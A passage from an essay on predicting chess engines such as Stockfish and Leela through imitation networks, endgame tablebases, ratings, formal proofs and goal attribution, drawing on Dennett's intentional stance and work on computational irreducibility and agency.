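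Leela's results without a queen are very different from Stockfish's. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says that in blitz, where players have a few minutes each, a human needs to be close to International Master strength to break even. The amateur doesn't mention playing against a clock, so the two cases are not directly comparable. Still, Leela and Stockfish have the same goal, and much of the difference comes from the assumptions built into each engine about its opponent.

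Leela has also played at smaller odds. In Jerusalem in November 2025, strong club players and masters played it for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports blitz matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), he describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents without a knight. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half over 30 games, and only Jeffery Xiong did so.

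| Leela's odds | Opponents | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14 out of 16 (88%) |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 (68%) |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44.5 out of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22 out of 31 (71%) |
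| Queen for a knight | Mostly International Masters | Mostly 3 minutes | Over 86% of the first 300 games |
| Queen for a knight | Xiong | Mostly 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 (41%) |

Kaufman calls the starting position in the last two rows "resignable", meaning that a strong player would normally resign it against a strong opponent. A forecast based on the position's likely minimax value would therefore have been wrong in most of these games. But predicting that Leela would win because it is stronger would also have been a poor forecast for the match against Xiong.

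The opponent's thinking time matters as much as the pieces do. At rook odds, Leela scored about as well against the Jerusalem players as against top grandmasters, who were rated about 550 points higher but had only a few minutes. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 rating points to the human. Even with that time, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy, according to the website Lichess, which compares players' moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with 90–92%.

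Results from casual online games probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares results at many odds and suggests that people who begin to win consistently either stop or move on to harder odds, while those who keep losing carry on. People may also play worse than usual because they copy Leela's fast pace. The Jerusalem event avoids the first problem because the organisers fixed the number of games. But many of its players were young and may have been stronger than their ratings implied.

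A piece is worth more to a stronger player, so we can't just subtract a fixed number of rating points for each missing piece and then apply the Elo formula. In remarks quoted in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around International Master level, 600 at a rating of 1800, and 300 at 1100. For an average eight-year-old, it may be worth only 50, because both players will probably lose several pieces by accident.

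Even a near-beginner can beat Leela if the odds are large enough. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 normal games of chess, but after several attempts beat Leela when it played without its bishops and knights. The commenter thought Leela's search was much less powerful when it had few moves to search through. With only a king and a rook left, Leela had so few possible moves that its opponent could check each one for danger.

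## Forecasting a known optimizer without attributing a goal

Someone who has an engine's code can forecast its play without attributing a goal to it. They could train a network to copy its moves, look up the result in a table of solved positions, rely on its past results, or prove something about the code. Each of these can be a shortcut, just as attributing a goal can, but building the shortcut can take more computation than running the engine.

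### Training a network to copy Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer to predict the evaluation Stockfish 16 would reach by searching. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, takes a position and a move and predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest expected value, without examining any replies.

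On positions from another month's games, the network chose Stockfish's top move 69.4% of the time. A typical position has about 29 legal moves, so random guessing would match Stockfish only a few per cent of the time. Size helped surprisingly little, since a smaller network with 9 million parameters matched Stockfish 64.2% of the time.

This forecasts a single move much better than a whole game. If each prediction independently had a 69.4% chance of being right, five in a row would all be right about 16% of the time, and forty in a row about once in two million attempts. Pebblebed's *Introducing Nous* describes a similar decline in an engine that drafts a whole line of play at once. Five moves ahead, about a quarter of the line still matches the game.

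The copy is also weaker than the original. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and the Stockfish procedure that supplied its training data was rated 2706, which implies an expected score of about 91% for Stockfish against the network. Anyone who used the copy to forecast Stockfish's results would therefore greatly underestimate Stockfish.

Researchers have since built stronger networks that play without search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network of 191 million parameters on games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. It reaches 2374 when it picks a move in a single run and 2466 when it evaluates the position after each legal move, compared with 2299 on the same scale for Ruoss and colleagues' network. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, then trained the network further by having it play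 itself, still without search, and gained at most about 17 points. *CHSM8* (2026) rates several recent networks without search between 2230 and 2580, based on games against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. These networks play better, but they don't necessarily predict Stockfish better, since Monroe and colleagues' network, for example, learned from Leela.

### How much of the search a network can replace

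Some of the disagreement over the remaining 30% of Stockfish's moves has nothing to do with difficult calculation, so not all of that 30% should be treated as irreducible. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, compared Stockfish 17 with the moves that Ruoss and colleagues had stored from Stockfish 16. In a sample of 100 positions, the newer engine chose the stored move only 52–64% of the time, depending on how deeply it searched. When several moves are almost equally good, a small change in the program or the processor's speed can change the choice. Because the original moves were chosen under a 50-millisecond limit, the code and the position do not fully specify the result. A fairer test of irreducibility would fix the search depth and use one thread, as SPEC does.

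But near-ties do not explain all the errors. Mészáros and colleagues also used 1,000 unusual puzzles in which normally only one move is good. Stockfish 17 found the first move in 97–99% of them, while a network they had trained on the stored moves found it in 68%.

Miłosz and colleagues showed more directly where networks without search fail. They gave Monroe and colleagues' network positions with a forced checkmate and required it to find a correct move at every step:

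| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer solutions give the network more chances to make a mistake, and their first moves are also harder to find. If the right first move turns a mate in five into a typical mate in four, the network finds that first move only about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). The same calculation gives 94% for a mate in three.

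Search makes up for much of this weakness. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports an engine rated 1,658 when its network chooses moves alone and 3,251 when it makes 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A network can therefore replace search in many ordinary positions, but in others nobody has found a substitute for working through the continuations. This is consistent with Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility, which requires a method to be right every time.

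### When a shortcut repays its cost

Ruoss and colleagues used roughly 8,680 days of Stockfish's running time, shared among many processors, to produce their training data. They then trained the network on 128 of Google's specialised chips. The network takes about 57 milliseconds per position, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the Stockfish procedure it copies.

Suppose that a shortcut costs B to build and u for each forecast, while simulation costs s. The shortcut saves effort overall only if the number of forecasts is greater than

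B/(s − u).

In this case, the network must forecast about 510 million positions before it saves as much computing time as generating its training data alone required. Running Stockfish for a single forty-move game takes about a minute. The network is worthwhile only for someone who needs an enormous number of forecasts, or who needs each one quickly and can leave the training to someone else.

A faster method does not always use less computation either. Monroe and colleagues estimate that Ruoss and colleagues' network performs 427 billion operations per move, the same order of magnitude as the number a fast processor core can perform in 1.5 seconds. Much of the network's speed therefore comes from the specialised chip. Monroe and colleagues' own network chooses a move in one run with only 7.6 billion operations, so it is a clearer example of a shortcut.

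Both networks learned from engines built to win, but a copy does not necessarily need a goal. Ruoss and colleagues' main network estimates winning chances, and the program around it picks the move with the highest estimate. They also trained networks to predict Stockfish's move directly, without estimating who would win. In a test with small networks, the move-predicting ones matched 56.7% of Stockfish's moves, compared with 63.0% for those that estimated winning chances. Much of the gap came from having less training data, because each position supplies one best move but about 29 estimates.

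### Tables built backwards from checkmate

An endgame table gives the exact outcome of each position, whereas a network only approximates it. To see how such a table is built, consider a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing no stones has lost. A player facing one or two can take them all and win. With three stones, both moves leave the opponent in a winning position, so the player loses. Continuing in this way shows that four and five stones are wins and six is a loss. The table suggests a formula in which the player to move loses when the number of stones is a multiple of three.

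For chess, a program first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program builds the tables with the fewest pieces first. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls this method retrograde analysis and notes that researchers used it in solving nine men's morris, awari and draughts. Nobody has found a general formula for chess endings, so a forecaster has to use the table as the shortcut.

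Deep Blue had tables for endings with five pieces, including the kings, and for some with six. The first complete seven-piece tables took six months on a supercomputer at Moscow State University and filled 140 terabytes, according to *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014). Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free set, which revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. A seven-piece set covers about 424 trillion positions, roughly one in 10³⁰ of all chess positions.

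The eight-piece tables that Marc Bourzutschky computed and Lichess published in 2026 cover only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path. A program can fix these pawns in place and work on one arrangement at a time, using about 82.5 gigabytes of memory. In *Tablebase suggestion*, de Man (posting as syzygy, 2026) estimates that the largest eight-piece tables without pawns would need at least 37.2 terabytes of shared memory. De Man also notes that work on some nine-piece tables has begun.

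If Stockfish has a won position and both it and the forecaster consult endgame tablebases, the forecaster can be certain that Stockfish will win. The forecaster may still not know which moves it will play, because several can preserve the win. An engine without tablebases may play a move that gives up the win.

This method still depends on the aim of the game. Retrograde analysis starts from checkmate, and the forecaster has to assume that the player prefers winning, because a player who wanted to lose could use the same table to find losing moves.

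### Past results and new games

A chess rating can forecast a player's results without attributing a goal to the player. As Regan (2015) points out in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, it depends only on the player's results and the opponents' ratings. If someone reversed Stockfish's preferences so that it tried to get checkmated, its rating would soon be very low and would correctly forecast that it would keep losing.

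Establishing a rating takes time. Regan notes that 100 games a year is a lot even for a professional, whereas a good election poll often needs about 1,200 people. For two equal players who never draw, the standard error is about 35 rating points after 100 games and about 10 after 1,200.

A track record also depends on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' network had a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest three reasons: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling such networks grandmasters, partly because nobody has tested them in slow games.

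A well-established rating lead does not determine who wins a particular tournament. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, which implies an expected score of about 77% for Stockfish. Yet Monroe and colleagues report that Leela, using their type of network, had beaten Stockfish in the final of one computer tournament and finished first in two others.

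If the rules change, knowing a program's goal can provide information that its past results cannot. Suppose that the player who gets checkmated now wins. The reversed Stockfish's rating still implies that it will lose, but someone who knows that it tries to get checkmated will expect it to win.

Mészáros and colleagues' experiments show that knowing the goal may not be enough. They entered their copying network in tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. Besides ordinary chess, the programs played Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. In Horde, Black wins by capturing everything. The percentages are each player's share of the available points:

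| Player | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, level 4 | 75% | 79% | 88% |
| Stockfish, level 3 | 64% | 71% | 76% |
| Copying network | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Stockfish, level 2 | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| Stockfish, level 1 | 34% | 39% | 44% |
| Stockfish, level 0 | 19% | 23% | 27% |

The engines kept the same order in all three games, while the network fell from third place to fifth and then last. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to know that the engines search from whatever position they face, while the network relies on what it learned from ordinary games. The network's earlier results and the assumption that all six players wanted to win would not have been enough.

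Knowing Stockfish's precise goal helps in predicting how it would handle Horde, a chess variant in which White has no king. Standard Stockfish aims for checkmate, but as Black it would have no king to checkmate. It cannot play Horde at all, so Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports other rules. One could not infer this problem from Stockfish's rating in ordinary chess.

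The difference between the network's results in chess and Chess960 almost disappeared on Lichess, where its ratings were 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings, so the unfamiliar starting positions weakened the network's human opponents too. But the researchers could not choose the opponents, and each rating came from only 100 games.

Results on one task can also fail to carry over to another task in the same game. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network only on puzzles. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 rating points. *CHSM8* describes an even larger gap in C1-4B, a language model trained to solve chess problems. In 1,000 full games against the limited Stockfish, C1-4B drew 12 and won none.

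### Judging players by their moves

A game provides one result but dozens of moves, so comparing a player's moves with a strong engine's should reveal the player's skill from fewer games than results alone would. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) analysed more than 1.5 billion moves this way. Suppose the engine's estimate is 0.60 expected points for its best move and 0.55 for the player's move. The player has lost 0.05 expected points. The sum of these losses over a game measures how accurately the player played.

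In elite games, Carlsen lost an average of 0.66 points per game by this measure and Bobby Fischer lost 0.75. The two are practically equal on Ismail's broader score, which takes results into account. One possible reason is that Fischer's moves provoked more mistakes from his opponents, which the first measure doesn't count because the engine assumes perfect replies.

The method stops working when the player is stronger than the judge. The best version of Stockfish in Ismail's data had a loss of −0.29 points per game. A loss can be negative when the judging engine rates a position higher after Stockfish's move than before. Ismail also notes that a player with access to a better engine than the judge's could manipulate the score.

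Comparing moves also reintroduces an assumption about the player's goal. A player who needs only a draw to win a match may sensibly choose a safe move worth 0.50 over a risky one worth 0.60. The engine will count this as a loss of 0.10 points, even though it was the better choice for winning the match.

Regan uses such comparisons to look for cheating, which requires both assessing how well someone played and predicting how well they should have played. Matching many of an engine's moves is weak evidence of cheating if an honest player of the same strength would have found them too.

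### Proving a result without running the program

For a sorting program, a proof can replace a track record altogether. Insertion sort takes the items in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. A single item is always in order. If the first k items are in order, inserting the next one after everything smaller and before everything larger puts the first k + 1 in order. The whole list must therefore end up sorted, however long it is. The program only moves items, so none can disappear. (The proof needs this step, because a program that always returned an empty list would also return a sorted list.)

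We can now predict that the program will return a sorted list for every possible input, without running it. We cannot predict from the proof alone which number will be in the middle of a particular list. We did not need to assume that the program wants a sorted list, although someone had to decide that sorted order was the property worth proving.

Years of successful use do not prove that a program will never fail. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that a widely used sorting program in Java could never crash. They found that it could crash on certain very long lists, and then proved that a corrected version would not.

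The results of some chess strategies can be proved in advance. In 2015, Filip Marić and colleagues used a computer proof assistant to prove that a short strategy for king and rook against king always wins when the side with the rook moves first. Nobody could prove the same of Stockfish from the normal starting position, because it often draws.

Proving that a program has a given property takes mostly human effort. Gerwin Klein and colleagues needed about 20 person-years, including work on their tools, to prove that an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code meets its specification. Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no general method can decide whether any given program's output has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A proof about code also holds only if its assumptions do, so a faulty processor can still produce the wrong answer.

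### Trusting a more capable successor

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares considered a much harder case in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). A program trying to build a more capable successor cannot predict the successor's actions in detail, for the same reason that a weak chess player cannot predict Kasparov's moves. They asked whether the program could still prove that those actions would achieve its goal. They used formal proof as a simplified model of careful reasoning.

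Suppose the program takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action will achieve a goal G. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same system, but can find proofs that the first program would never find. The first program can establish that the successor will have a proof for any action the successor takes. To conclude that those actions will achieve G, the first program must be able to prove in T that if T proves an action will achieve G, then the action will achieve G.

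Löb's theorem prevents this. Write □φ for "T proves φ". For any system T that includes ordinary arithmetic, the theorem states that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ. If T could prove this conditional for every claim of the form "this action will achieve G", it would prove all those claims, including the false ones. Taking φ to be "0 = 1" gives Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

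The program can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. If T₁ consists of T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, a program using T₁ can trust a successor that uses T₀. But each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and a chain that starts with T₁₀₀ reaches T₀ after only a hundred successors.

Too much trust in its own future versions causes a different problem for a program. If its goal is for someone to eventually press a button, it may reason each day that tomorrow's version will act only in ways that lead to the button being pressed, so it can safely wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

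In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made some progress by using probabilities instead of proofs. Their method, logical induction, learns to treat its own later estimates as reliable, but this does not guarantee that a successor will act well.

Even if the original plan had worked, the forecast would still have included a goal. The first program would have predicted that its successor would achieve G by whatever actions it chose, much as Yudkowsky predicts that his friend will reach the airport. But the program would have derived its successor's goal and competence from the code, whereas Yudkowsky has to rely on what he knows of his friend.

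Compared with the four alternatives, goal attribution needs little preparation and can sometimes be used in a situation with no past results:

| Method | What it predicts | Cost to build | Cost to use | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned imitation | The next move, often but not always | Years of processor time, plus training | One or more runs of a network | Long calculations, unfamiliar rules |
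| Stored solutions | The exact result of perfect play | Months of computing, terabytes of storage | One lookup | Most positions with more than seven pieces, imperfect players |
| Track record | The average score | Many games | A little arithmetic | New opponents, rules or tasks |
| Proof from design | A chosen property, for every input covered | Sometimes years of skilled work | Almost nothing | Properties too hard to prove, successors using an equally strong system |
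| Goal attribution | The likely result, but few of the steps | Little, if the goal and competence are known | A short inference | Equal opponents, too little control, a wrong goal |

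## Whether the goal becomes redundant once exact simulation is possible

Suppose a predictor has unlimited computing power and the complete specification of a game between Stockfish and a weaker program. It can simulate every move and read off the result, so it does not need to know that Stockfish is trying to win. Attributing a goal saves computation for a bounded predictor, but this one does not need to save any. The philosopher Daniel Dennett nevertheless argued that such a predictor would miss something real if it left goals out.

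### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what its designers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. But to predict what the clock will do when full of liquid helium, they have to use the physical stance.

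The third strategy, the intentional stance, treats the system as a rational agent. The forecaster works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The forecaster then predicts that the system will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Yudkowsky's forecast that his friend will reach the airport is an example. The stance can also narrow the possibilities for a single step. Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical chess position have any merit.

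In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. This excludes cases where the stance adds no predictive power, even though it seems to fit everything. He imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would not move, and the lectern doesn't, but we already knew it would stay put and chose its belief and desire to match. People are free to take the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

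### The Martian and the stockbroker

Robert Nozick suggested an objection to this view involving Martians who understand us as well as engineers understand a thermostat. They could follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing share prices days ahead without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. If we have beliefs and desires only because the intentional stance predicts us well, we seem to have none from the Martians' point of view.

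Dennett replies that the Martians would overlook a pattern that is really there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements and sounds, and the market would have reacted the same way. Martians who did not realise this would have missed something about the market, even though all their predictions were correct.

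He also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, who both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, learn that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and ask him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including how the driver slows at a junction and avoids a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian without the idea of a goal.

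Dennett notices a flaw in this story. A Martian who competes with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concludes that beings who communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another. This implies that the Martians would have the concept of a goal, but they might not need it to make predictions.

Ten years later, Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. The pattern doesn't have to fit perfectly, because the description can include a list of exceptions. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones, except for nine dots of the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Identifying one dot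 among 900 takes about ten bits, so a short statement of the pattern and a list of the nine exceptions need little more than 90 bits.

He applies this to a chess program running inside the Game of Life. Life patterns can carry out any computation, so some enormous pattern plays chess against itself. This system is fully specified, because the rule and the starting cells are known exactly. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal computer would take about 10¹³ cells, which would need a screen about three kilometres across if each cell were one millimetre wide. Someone who recognised the chess program could guess White's next move in their head, instead of updating trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps.

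### What the Martian loses

The Martian loses no accuracy by using the physical stance. Dennett acknowledges in a footnote that its predictions beat those from the design stance, which in turn beat those from the intentional stance. He says that the physical stance requires a great deal of computation and sacrifices "portability". The computation is no obstacle to a predictor with unlimited computing power. Portability matters because someone who knows that a driver wants to reach the airport can use the same forecast in another city. But a Martian with the full specification of the other city could simulate that journey too. Without that specification, the goal would help because the Martian would lack information, not computing power.

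The stockbroker example supports a weaker conclusion than Dennett draws from it. To predict "an order for 500 shares" instead of a series of sounds, the Martian needs a description that groups many different sounds together. This is a coarse-graining, like counting the cars in a pair of cells, and it need not involve a goal. Dennett compares the many ways of placing an order to the many possible designs of a spark plug, which has no goals. A predictor also needs the concept of checkmate to say who won a chess game, but does not have to assume that either player was aiming for it.

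In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a better reason for including goals. He asks why we should not always prefer a chemical explanation of an animal's behavior, since chemistry is deeper and more precise. He answers that an animal may look for food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells. Chemistry can explain each episode separately, but the episodes may have nothing in common except that the animal could get food and moved in a way likely to get it. (To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that only resemble ones in which the movement would bring food.) Someone who never mentions food-seeking will miss what the episodes have in common.

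Under Bennett's unity condition, we may attribute a goal only if it brings together episodes that we could not otherwise group. The condition excludes an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, because one stimulus and one movement cover every case. It also excludes thermostats, which Dennett accepts as very simple believers. Stockfish easily meets the condition, because its moves in a thousand games have no common shape and the simplest description of them all is that they tend to help it win.

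Knowing people's goals and beliefs can also help us identify which changes would affect their behaviour. Dennett's example is a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". It will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, and the colour of the letters matters much less than their meaning. The Martian cannot learn this from one exact simulation of the street, because it includes only the actual sign. The Martian would have to run more simulations with different signs.

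A critic can reply that a Martian with unlimited computing power can do exactly that. It can simulate every variation and find any pattern in the results by searching through all short descriptions of them. The pattern also adds no information, because a short program that runs the rule already describes every result. Dennett's test sets the low standard that a description be shorter than a complete list, and in the Game of Life the rule meets it far more easily than any account of chess strategy does. On this view, goals are only a convenience for people who cannot simulate. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's own sketch of such a position, in which there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, but talking about them is "practically indispensable".

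The critic's points about prediction and bits are correct, but they don't show that goals are unreal. Row 8 of the Rule 90 pattern has only two black cells, which is true even though it follows from the rule and so adds no information to it. Similarly, if Stockfish overcomes a wide range of obstacles to winning, that is a fact about Stockfish even though its code implies it. A Martian who ran every simulation would miss this fact unless it compared them, and finding the pattern that way would amount to attributing a goal. Without the comparison, the Martian lacks an explanation in Bennett's sense, though it could work one out whenever it chose to.

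### The cook and the sealed safe

So far, the goal has been a description that someone gives from outside the system. The goal can also be a working part of the system, in which case an exact simulation might have to include it, whether or not anyone recognises it there. *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) explores this idea with a story about John, a cook. On some mornings John remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he remembers travelling in Vietnam and makes pho.

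One night, scientists scan John's apartment, including his brain, in perfect detail. They lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which simulates the apartment until breakfast. The story assumes that physics is deterministic and that a computer can calculate it exactly. John makes the omelette, and when the scientists open the safe, they find that the computer predicted it. They tell him that his feelings that morning had no effect on his choice, because the state of the apartment the night before had already determined what happened in the safe.

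Krumm and Müller think that this conclusion depends on how the computer reached its answer. If it used some unrelated method, John has reason to worry. But perhaps every successful simulation has to include something that corresponds to his memory of his wife. In that case, the memory was needed to produce the prediction in the safe as well as his choice in the kitchen. If John identifies himself with his thoughts and feelings rather than the particular matter in his brain, he can still regard himself as the source of the decision, no matter when the computer finishes.

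A process has computational sourcehood if other systems can typically reproduce its results only through an almost exact step-by-step simulation that includes all its relevant parts. This excludes different methods even if they are slower, whereas computational irreducibility concerns only whether a faster method exists.

### Why the conjecture is hard to state

Krumm and Müller conjecture that many processes have computational sourcehood. To make this precise, they ask whether a universal machine U, given the description of another machine T and an input, has to simulate T step by step. Textbook universal machines do. One designed by Frederick Hennie keeps a copy of T's tape, looks up T's next instruction, updates the copy and repeats. After each cycle, anyone can read T's current configuration (its tape, internal state and head position) from U's own tape. In symbols,

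configuration of T at step t = φ(configuration of U at time τ(t)),

where φ is a fixed method of reading U's tape, and τ(t) is the time when U finishes simulating step t.

It is much harder to say what every universal machine must do. Krumm and Müller considered four versions of the conjecture. Under the first, every universal machine simulates every T in this way. A counterexample is a T that spends a very long time computing a large prime number and then halts without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise T from its description and halt immediately, with the same empty output. The second version therefore required step-by-step simulation for only infinitely many machines T. This is too easy to satisfy, because adding unused internal states to a single machine produces infinitely many copies of it. The third version required a "sufficiently diverse" collection of machines.

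It is also hard to decide which methods φ to allow. If φ can be any computable function, a clock simulates everything. A machine that only counts steps eventually shows the number t, and φ can then do the whole computation by running T for t steps. This works even if φ has to finish in time proportional to the length of the data it reads. The clock would count as a simulation of John, although it contains nothing that corresponds to his memories.

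Restricting φ to simple methods causes the opposite problem. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates T faithfully but keeps each cell of T's working tape encrypted except while using it. The simulation goes through all of T's steps, but no simple method can read T's configuration from it. Their argument for this is informal and depends on three assumptions that they state but do not prove.

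Their fourth version drops the simplicity requirement and instead requires φ to preserve structure. If two configurations of T are almost the same, the configurations of U that represent them should also be almost the same. This excludes at least the simplest version of the clock trick, in which a tiny change in what φ produces can require an enormous change in the number on the clock. But Krumm and Müller have no general definition of "almost the same", and suspect it may have to depend on what the parts of each machine do. The conjecture therefore still has no settled formulation and has not been proved.

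If some version of it is true, a general method of exact prediction would typically have to compute with any goal that is a working part of the process. For example, Stockfish chooses a move by comparing scores for the positions it could reach, and those scores reflect its aim of winning. If Stockfish has computational sourcehood, any general method that predicts it exactly must typically include something that plays the role of those scores. This would apply even to a predictor with unlimited computing power, although such a predictor would not have to mention the goal.

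Other goals would not appear in the simulation in this way. Wolfram's ten-state machine, which he selected for winning at matching pennies, does not look ahead or keep track of its score. An exact simulation would contain its ten states and nothing that represents winning. The predictor would still have to look at the pattern of the machine's results to find out that it tends to win.

### Free will, autonomy and Rule 30

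Krumm and Müller were responding to earlier attempts to connect unpredictability with free will. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram suggested that human decisions seem free because the brain, though it follows definite laws, carries out an irreducible computation. Lloyd reached a similar conclusion from his theorem about predicting deciders. A person cannot in general know what she will decide without going through a process at least as long as the decision itself, so the decision feels open to her.

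The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that this explains only why a will might seem free. Krumm and Müller report that he called Wolfram's account "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". Whether an observer can foresee a decision depends partly on the observer's knowledge and computing power, and it is not obvious why that should determine whether the person deciding was free. Sourcehood was meant to avoid this objection, since it depends on how the decision comes about and not on how long it takes to predict.

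Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the much stronger claim that unpredictability is part of what makes a system autonomous. Azadi defines an autonomous system as one that has internal states that do not depend only on its current input, generates some actions from its own internal logic, and both senses and changes its environment. Azadi argues that any such system can carry out every possible computation, so some questions about its future are undecidable and some of its behaviour is irreducible.

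The argument has serious gaps. Azadi tries to show that all autonomous systems are universal by constructing one that simulates a universal machine, but this shows only that some are. A heating controller with a timer seems to meet the three conditions, yet it has only a few states and is easy to predict. Azadi adds that the system must be able to pursue arbitrary goals, but many animals and machines that pursue goals can pursue only a few.

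The definition of irreducibility fails too. It requires that, for almost every input i,

K(P(i) | i) ≥ T(i) − c,

where K(P(i) | i) is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input, T(i) is the number of steps the process takes, and c is a constant. But a fixed program can always run the process on i, so the left-hand side never exceeds some fixed number. The condition can therefore hold only for processes that nearly always finish within a fixed number of steps. Even Rule 30, the best-known candidate for irreducibility, would fail the definition.

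Azadi also holds that no AI system can have genuine agency, however complex it is. Computers can run Rule 110 and any other universal program. So even on Azadi's account, universality and irreducibility are not enough to make something an agent.

Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, declines to infer agency from computational hardness. Clech first defines agency without mentioning computation. An agent must have several coherent options, prior causes must not settle which one it takes, and the act itself must be what first singles out that option. Clech then asks what would follow if no fast method could identify the act in advance, but a short record let anyone check it quickly afterwards. Under these and other assumptions, P would differ from NP. Clech does not claim to have shown that human decisions satisfy the assumptions. A fully specified system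 cannot be an agent in this sense, however hard it is to predict, because its rule and starting state settle everything it does.

Rule 30 shows that difficulty of prediction is a poor sign of agency on less demanding definitions too. Its centre column may be as hard to predict as anything of its size, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it is steering towards a result. Unlike the driver on the way to the airport, Rule 30 does not compensate for disturbances. Changing a single distant cell in the starting row can change the centre cell a million steps later.

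A system can also pursue a goal and be easy to predict. A program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly steers every game towards a win or a draw, yet all its moves fit in a small table. A good chess engine has the same aim, but its moves are hard to predict because chess is complicated enough to require a long search.

### Whether the attributed goal is a fact or a choice

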